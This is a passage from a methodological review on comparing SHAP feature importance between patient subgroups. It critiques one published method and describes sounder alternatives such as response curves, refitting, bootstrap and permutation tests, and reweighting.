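where *μ* is the mean absolute SHAP value in a group, *σ*² is the variance of those absolute values across patients, and *n* is the number of patients explained. This is a test of the quantity that depends on a feature's spread. Suppose each year of age worsens a health score by 0.02 in people with and without diabetes alike, but age has a standard deviation of 10 years in the first group and 13 in the second. With each group as its own background, the mean absolute SHAP values are 0.16 and 0.21. Explaining 100 people per group gives *T* = 5.9 and a *p*-value of about 0.02, so the test would report a changed relationship where none exists.

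The test is also lenient, because Sriram and colleagues kept any pair with a *p*-value below 0.3, and about 30% of unchanged relationships would pass that threshold by chance even if the test worked perfectly. The variance in the formula doesn't include the variation from retraining the networks. The third step accepts a causal direction when a test finds no significant difference, but a test can also miss a difference because a group is small.

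They applied the method to a US health survey of 253,680 people, 39,977 of whom had diabetes or prediabetes. The method found 19 changed associations and classed nine of them as causal differences, including the effects of age on general health and of sex on smoking. An older method based on linear regression classed 12 of 68 changed associations as causal. The paper takes the higher share, 47% compared with 18%, as evidence of greater sensitivity. But sensitivity is the share of true differences that a method detects, and the true differences in these data are unknown. A method that classed every changed association as causal would have a share of 100%, even if many of those classifications were wrong.

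Some of the results can't be right. One arrow runs from having a cholesterol test to age, and the researchers say that a test can't cause age. A second analysis compared 2,669 sepsis patients with hypertension and 512 without it. The regression method indicated a change in how a growth hormone marker affects the age at which doctors diagnosed hypertension. Patients without hypertension have no such age, so the two groups can't be compared on it. The neural-network method found one changed association in the sepsis data, between a liver enzyme and cholesterol, and classed it as causal.

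The title describes the method as a tool for generating causal hypotheses, which is a reasonable aim, and the limitations section openly lists hidden confounding, measurement error, selection and feedback loops as threats. However, the abstract says that the method "identified clinically meaningful and subgroup-specific causal changes", and the discussion explains the result for age by saying that diabetes makes health decline faster as people get older. That hypothesis is plausible and predates the analysis, but the study shows only that some statistical relationships differ between the groups. Simulated data with known causal differences could show how many of the nine arrows to expect by mistake, but the paper compares the methods only on real data, where the right answer is unknown.

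## How can feature importance be compared across subgroups more soundly?

Comparing feature importance across subgroups is safer when it starts with a question, because different questions need different calculations. A hospital may want to know whether its model responds differently to blood pressure in women and men. Someone deciding which measurements to collect may ask whether blood pressure predicts strokes better in one sex. A doctor needs to know whether lowering blood pressure prevents more strokes in one sex than in the other. Most published comparisons started with two SHAP rankings and then tried to interpret the difference.

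### Does the model respond differently?

The analyst can answer this by querying one model on one output scale. For each patient in a group, set blood pressure to a chosen value *v*, leave the other features alone and run the model. The average prediction is one point on the group's response curve:

$$R_g(v)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g} f(v,\,x_{i,\text{other}})$$

Here *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of patients in group *g*. Repeating this for other values of *v* gives the whole curve. An analyst who instead plots attributions against blood pressure should use the same background for both groups.

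The comparison should cover only values that are common in both groups. In the stroke example, the middle 90% of pressures runs from 97 to 163 mm Hg in group A and from 144 to 176 in group B, so the shared range is 144 to 163. Over that range, the log-odds rise by 0.03 × 19 = 0.57 in both groups. Group B's curve is higher because more of its patients have diabetes, but the curves are parallel. The comparison correctly shows no difference in response, although the SHAP scores with separate backgrounds were 0.479 and 0.239. The curves would not be parallel on the probability scale, because the groups have different baseline risks.

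Curves can also differ even when the model applies the same formula to everyone. Suppose each mm Hg adds 0.03 to the log-odds for patients without diabetes and 0.05 for patients with it. The average slope is then 0.032 in group A, where 10% have diabetes, and 0.038 in group B, where 40% do. Averaging both curves over the same set of patients removes this difference. If group membership is a feature, the analyst changes only the recorded group between the two curves. If each group has its own model, the analyst runs both models on the same patients.

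A regression can estimate the difference in response with an interaction term:

$$\text{log-odds}=\alpha+\beta x+\delta g+\gamma\,g\,x$$

where *x* is blood pressure and *g* is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. The slope is *β* in group A and *β* + *γ* in group B. In the stroke example *γ* is zero, however much the spread of blood pressure differs.

A boosting model trained on many men and few women may have had too little data to learn a real difference between them, so parallel curves don't prove that the patients are alike.

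### Does predictive value differ?

To measure how much a feature helps prediction, researchers can fit two models within each group, one with all the features and one without the feature in question. They then compare the models' errors on new patients. Refitting matters because the second model can use other features to make up for the missing one. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, define the feature's importance in a population as

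$$\theta=E\bigl[(Y-f_{-s}(X_{-s}))^2\bigr]-E\bigl[(Y-f(X))^2\bigr]$$

where *f* is the best possible prediction of the outcome *Y* from all the features, and *f*<sub>−*s*</sub> is the best possible prediction without feature *s*.

Like SHAP scores, this measure can differ between groups even if the feature has the same effect in both, because the feature's spread may differ. Suppose the outcome were a continuous risk score with the same coefficients as the stroke model. Dropping blood pressure would raise the mean squared error by (0.03 × 20)² = 0.36 in group A and (0.03 × 10)² = 0.09 in group B.

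The estimate also depends on how well the models fit. Zhao and Williamson simulated 1,000 people with 60 features, two of which predicted a yes/no outcome. Each of those two had a true importance of 0.071. With logistic regression, the refitting estimate averaged 0.072, and its 95% confidence interval contained the true value in 88% of 200 simulations. With a random forest, the estimate averaged 0.059, and the interval contained the true value in 57.5% of simulations.

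A flexible model usually fits worse in a small group, so a feature could look less valuable in women only because the study included fewer of them. Repeating the analysis with equal numbers of patients and events from each group would show how much group size affects the comparison.

Overlapping features cause another problem. If a model includes both creatinine and eGFR, dropping either one barely reduces accuracy. Researchers can drop them together, or average the gain in accuracy from adding each feature to many subsets of the others, as Williamson and Feng (2020) do in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*. Their Shapley values measure how much each feature contributes to predictive accuracy, which can be assessed within a subpopulation. They write that valid statistical inference for a single person "appears difficult, if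 not impossible".

Zhao and Williamson's analysis of 611 HIV viruses shows the benefit of grouping features. The models used about 800 features to predict whether an antibody would neutralise each virus. Refitting and a second method both ranked the same three biologically relevant groups of features among the highest. The two methods agreed less on individual features, and the intervals from refitting often included zero.

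### Does a causal effect differ?

The strongest evidence of effect modification, meaning a causal effect that differs between groups, comes from randomised trials in which researchers specify the groups, outcome and scale in advance. Even then, most trials are too small to detect it. If half the participants are women, the standard error of the estimated effect is √2 times the overall standard error within each sex, and twice the overall standard error for the difference between the sexes. Detecting a difference as big as the overall effect therefore takes about four times as many participants as detecting the effect itself.

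Testing many subgroups produces findings that later studies can't repeat. Sechidis, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, recommend a planned workflow. Researchers first test for any variation in the treatment effect across features, then rank the features that might explain it and examine the top-ranked ones. Specialists from several disciplines weigh the results against outside evidence. The first test doesn't decide whether the later steps go ahead, because it may miss real variation.

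Shapley values can help with the ranking if they explain a model of the treatment effect instead of a model of the outcome. Nobody can observe one patient's outcome both with and without treatment, so Sechidis and colleagues first calculate a substitute for each patient's effect. In a trial that treats half the patients, it is

$$\psi=\begin{cases}\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_0+2\,(y-\hat\mu_1)&\text{with treatment}\\[2pt]\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_0-2\,(y-\hat\mu_0)&\text{without treatment}\end{cases}$$

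where *μ̂*<sub>1</sub> and *μ̂*<sub>0</sub> are the patient's predicted risks with and without treatment, and *y* is 1 if the patient died. Suppose those risks are 20% and 30%. A treated patient gets 1.5 after dying and −0.5 after surviving. If 20% of such patients die, the average is −0.1, the correct effect. A second model then predicts these values from the patients' features, and SHAP explains that model.

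The individual values are very noisy, since −0.5 and 1.5 are both far from −0.1. In a small trial, chance can therefore strongly affect which features rank highest.

The importance measure can also affect the ranking. *Evaluation of machine-learning models to measure individualized treatment effects* (2025) ranks features on three cancer datasets using SHAP for neural networks, coefficients for a lasso regression and other measures for tree-based models. If a biomarker's rank differs between models, the measure may be the cause. To find out whether the treatment effect depends on sex, researchers should include sex as a feature and compare the estimated effects for women and men. Comparing mean absolute SHAP values between the sexes would bring back the problem of spread.

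Outside randomised trials, treatment-effect models also require that the study measured every confounder (a factor that influences both treatment and outcome). SHAP doesn't check whether this requirement is met. Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfoundingSHAP* that SHAP can even give a confounder zero importance in a treatment-effect model.

In the earlier example, intensive treatment lowers the risk of death by 5 percentage points at either level of severity, so severity receives an attribution of zero. But severe cases receive the treatment more often, so the death rate is 25% among treated patients and 15% among untreated ones. Without adjustment for severity, the treatment appears to raise the risk by 10 percentage points.

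ConfoundingSHAP divides this bias among the measured features. Here it attributes all 15 points, the gap between +10 and −5, to severity. Applying it to women and men separately could show whether doctors' treatment decisions distort the comparison more in one sex. It can't detect a confounder that the study didn't record.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

Whichever measure researchers choose, they need an interval for the difference between the groups. A bootstrap of the whole analysis includes the variation from retraining that a test-set bootstrap misses:

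1. Draw patients with replacement, separately within each group, so that the group sizes stay the same.
2. Repeat every step on the new sample with a new random seed, including filling in missing values, selecting features, tuning and training.
3. Calculate the measure for each group on patients who weren't drawn, about 37% of the total, and subtract one result from the other.
4. Repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the differences is an approximate confidence interval.

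If step 2 splits the sample again, all copies of a patient must stay on the same side of the split.

Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, suggest repeating SHAP analyses over 1,000 bootstrap samples or several random seeds, but they don't say whether to refit the model each time. Full refitting can take a lot of computation. In the kidney-donor study, Schliephacke and colleagues tried 500 feature subsets for each type of model, with ten settings per subset and three-fold cross-validation. This required up to 15,000 fits per model type, so repeating it for 1,000 bootstrap samples would require up to 15 million. Researchers might have to use fewer samples or a simpler procedure for choosing features.

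Checking whether the groups' separate intervals overlap can miss a statistically significant difference. Suppose a feature scores 0.30 in women and 0.18 in men, each with a standard error of 0.04. The 95% intervals overlap (0.22–0.38 and 0.10–0.26), but the difference of 0.12 has a standard error of 0.057 and a 95% interval of 0.01–0.23, which excludes zero.

A shuffling test estimates how large a difference would arise if the group labels were irrelevant. The analyst randomly reassigns the labels, keeping the group sizes the same, then repeats the analysis and records the difference. After many shuffles, the *p*-value is approximately the share of shuffled differences at least as large as the real one.

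The test's null hypothesis is that group labels are unrelated to both the features and the outcome. In the stroke example, shuffling the labels gives both groups the same distribution of blood pressure, so the real difference in SHAP scores will look significant in a large enough study even though the coefficients are equal. To test whether the groups respond equally to the features, researchers can fit a model without interactions between group and feature, use it to simulate new outcomes for the real patients, and repeat the analysis on the simulated data. This preserves each group's feature distribution, but the result depends on that model being adequate.

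Testing many features requires a correction. With 20 independent features and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one *p*-value falls below 0.05. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of features, which here gives 0.0025. Another is to record the largest standardised difference across features in each shuffle, and count an observed standardised difference as significant only if it exceeds 95% of those maxima. This second method accounts for correlations between features.

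### Confidence intervals for SHAP itself

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) provides a theory of confidence intervals for mean absolute and mean squared SHAP. These means are taken over the marginal SHAP values of the true relationship between features and outcome, not of a particular fitted model. Averaging a fitted model's absolute SHAP values doesn't normally give a valid interval, because the model's errors carry over into the average. The paper's estimator corrects for errors in both the estimated relationship and the estimated SHAP values.

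Mean absolute SHAP needs an extra step because the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, where the usual corrections fail. Whitehouse and colleagues replace |*φ*| with the smooth function

$$|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$$

With *β* = 10, an attribution of 0.5 stays almost exactly 0.5, but one of 0.05 becomes 0.023. *β* must increase with the number of patients, fast enough to remove this distortion but not so fast that the corner returns too soon.

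The intervals are valid only in large samples and under several conditions. The outcome must be bounded, which any yes/no outcome is. The estimates of the relationship, the SHAP values and the correction terms must come from separate data and improve quickly enough as the sample grows. Very small non-zero attributions must not be too common.

Combining features from two patients must also never produce an impossible record. A model with creatinine, age, sex and eGFR breaks this condition, because eGFR is calculated from the other three. The estimated standard error for a feature with no importance shrinks towards zero, so Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for it.

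The paper doesn't derive an interval for a difference between groups. If the groups contain different patients and each serves as its own background, the two estimates are independent, and the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. Even if the interval is precise, the scores being compared depend on each feature's spread. The paper's simulations test how accurately the method estimates SHAP values, not how often the intervals contain the true value.

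### Giving both groups the same mix of patients

Weighting the patients can remove differences in how features are distributed between subgroups. In the stroke example, 10% of group A and 40% of group B have diabetes. To make this 25% in both groups, the analyst gives patients with diabetes a weight of 2.5 in group A and 0.625 in group B, and gives patients without diabetes a weight of 0.83 in group A and 1.25 in group B. If the background has the same mix, diabetes has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.8 × 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.30 in both groups.

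Blood pressure is harder to balance because the groups overlap less. To make group A resemble group B, the analyst must rely on the few patients in group A with high pressure, so 1,000 patients provide only about as much information as 180 would unweighted. Weighting group B to resemble group A is worse because group B has so few patients with low pressure that the weights have infinite variance, and a handful of patients can determine the result. Sechidis and colleagues warn of similar instability when researchers weight by the probability of treatment and some patients were almost certain to be treated or almost certain not to be. Restricting the comparison to the range of pressures the groups share avoids the most extreme weights, but the result then applies only to patients in that range.

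To balance several features, analysts usually train a model to predict group membership and derive the weights from its predictions. Weighting can't balance anything the study didn't measure. It can also remove part of the difference under study. For example, if women reach higher drug concentrations because they weigh less, balancing the sexes on body weight hides one reason the drug affects them differently.

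*Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) also compares people with similar characteristics, but searches for the subgroups in which two populations differ most in an outcome. In its heart-disease example, the gap between women and men is larger around ages 45–55 than at 56–62, a difference that a single average would hide. Because the search selects for large gaps, researchers should confirm them in new patients.

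### Explaining a difference in average prediction

Sometimes the question is only why a model predicts a higher average risk for one group. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) divides that gap among differences in the groups' make-up, such as the share of patients with high blood pressure, or the share of those patients who also have diabetes. A decision tree defines these categories.

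Suppose a decision tree predicts a stroke risk of 5% for patients without high blood pressure, 15% for those with high blood pressure alone, and 30% for those with both high blood pressure and diabetes.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with high blood pressure | 20% | 60% |
| Diabetes among those with high pressure | 25% | 50% |
| Average predicted risk | 7.75% | 15.5% |

Starting from group 1, changing the share of patients with high blood pressure adds 5.5 percentage points, and then changing the share with diabetes adds 2.25. In the reverse order, diabetes adds 0.75 points and high blood pressure adds 7.0. The averages are 6.25 points for high blood pressure and 1.5 for diabetes, which add up to the difference of 7.75. The tree is the same for both groups, so none of this difference comes from a different response to blood pressure.

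For a random forest or boosting model, the method analyses each tree and picks the one that leaves the least of the difference in average prediction between the groups unexplained. For other models, it trains a small tree to explain the difference. In a diabetes dataset, a neural network's average prediction was 0.083 higher for people with a stronger family history. Trees with ten endpoints left 73% of this difference unexplained when grown in the usual way, and 8.1% when grown to explain it. Over 250 comparisons between US states and years in census data, the unexplained share averaged less than 6% for every type of model.

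Bewley and colleagues note that a substitute tree may assign importance to features the original model doesn't use. The method also doesn't explain why the groups differ. In breast-cancer data, it attributed a fall in predicted malignancy mainly to more samples scoring low on one measure of the cell nucleus. We would need further evidence to tell whether biology or a change in testing caused this.

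### What to report

Sarpong and Commey end their 2026 taxonomy with a ten-item reporting checklist, which they present as a proposal, not an agreed standard. The table condenses the checklist and adds details that matter for comparing subgroups.

| Item | Details for a subgroup comparison |
|---|---|
| Model and output | One model or one per group; probability or log-odds |
| Features | Coding and grouping; signed or absolute attributions |
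| Reference data | Pooled or separate background; number of patients from each group |
| Value function | Marginal or conditional SHAP |
| Calculation | Software, number of samples, random seeds |
| Uncertainty | Interval for the between-group difference; number of features tested |
| Sanity check | Whether attributions change after retraining on shuffled outcomes |
| Stability | Results after refitting on resampled patients |
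| Known problems | Correlated features, unequal spread, few events in one group |

The sanity check shuffles outcomes rather than group labels, so it tests whether the explanations depend on what the model learned, not whether the groups differ.

### Models simple enough to read

Some studies could avoid much of this work by using a simpler model. In a logistic regression with an interaction between sex and blood pressure, one coefficient gives the difference in slope between men and women, and standard software reports its confidence interval. An additive model can do the same for curved relationships by fitting a separate curve for each sex.

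Simpler models don't always predict worse. In the kidney-donor study, a combination of several models had the highest AUC, 0.87, but it didn't perform significantly better than logistic regression. Logistic regression was also well calibrated from the start, whereas the tree-based models and the neural network needed correction. Zhang and colleagues accept SHAP explanations of complex models if researchers test their stability, but recommend keeping interpretable models as a benchmark when performance is comparable.

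However, even a familiar model such as logistic regression is hard to interpret coefficient by coefficient when it has hundreds of correlated features, like those in the kidney-donor study. A small regression can miss nonlinear relationships and interactions that a boosting model would find. Its coefficients are also no more causal than SHAP values unless the study design supports a causal reading.

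When researchers plan to compare one feature between two groups, a regression with few features and an interaction term is usually the better starting point. If a boosting model predicts clearly better on new patients, its response curves can show a nonlinear effect or interaction that the regression missed. Researchers can then add it to the regression and test it on other data.
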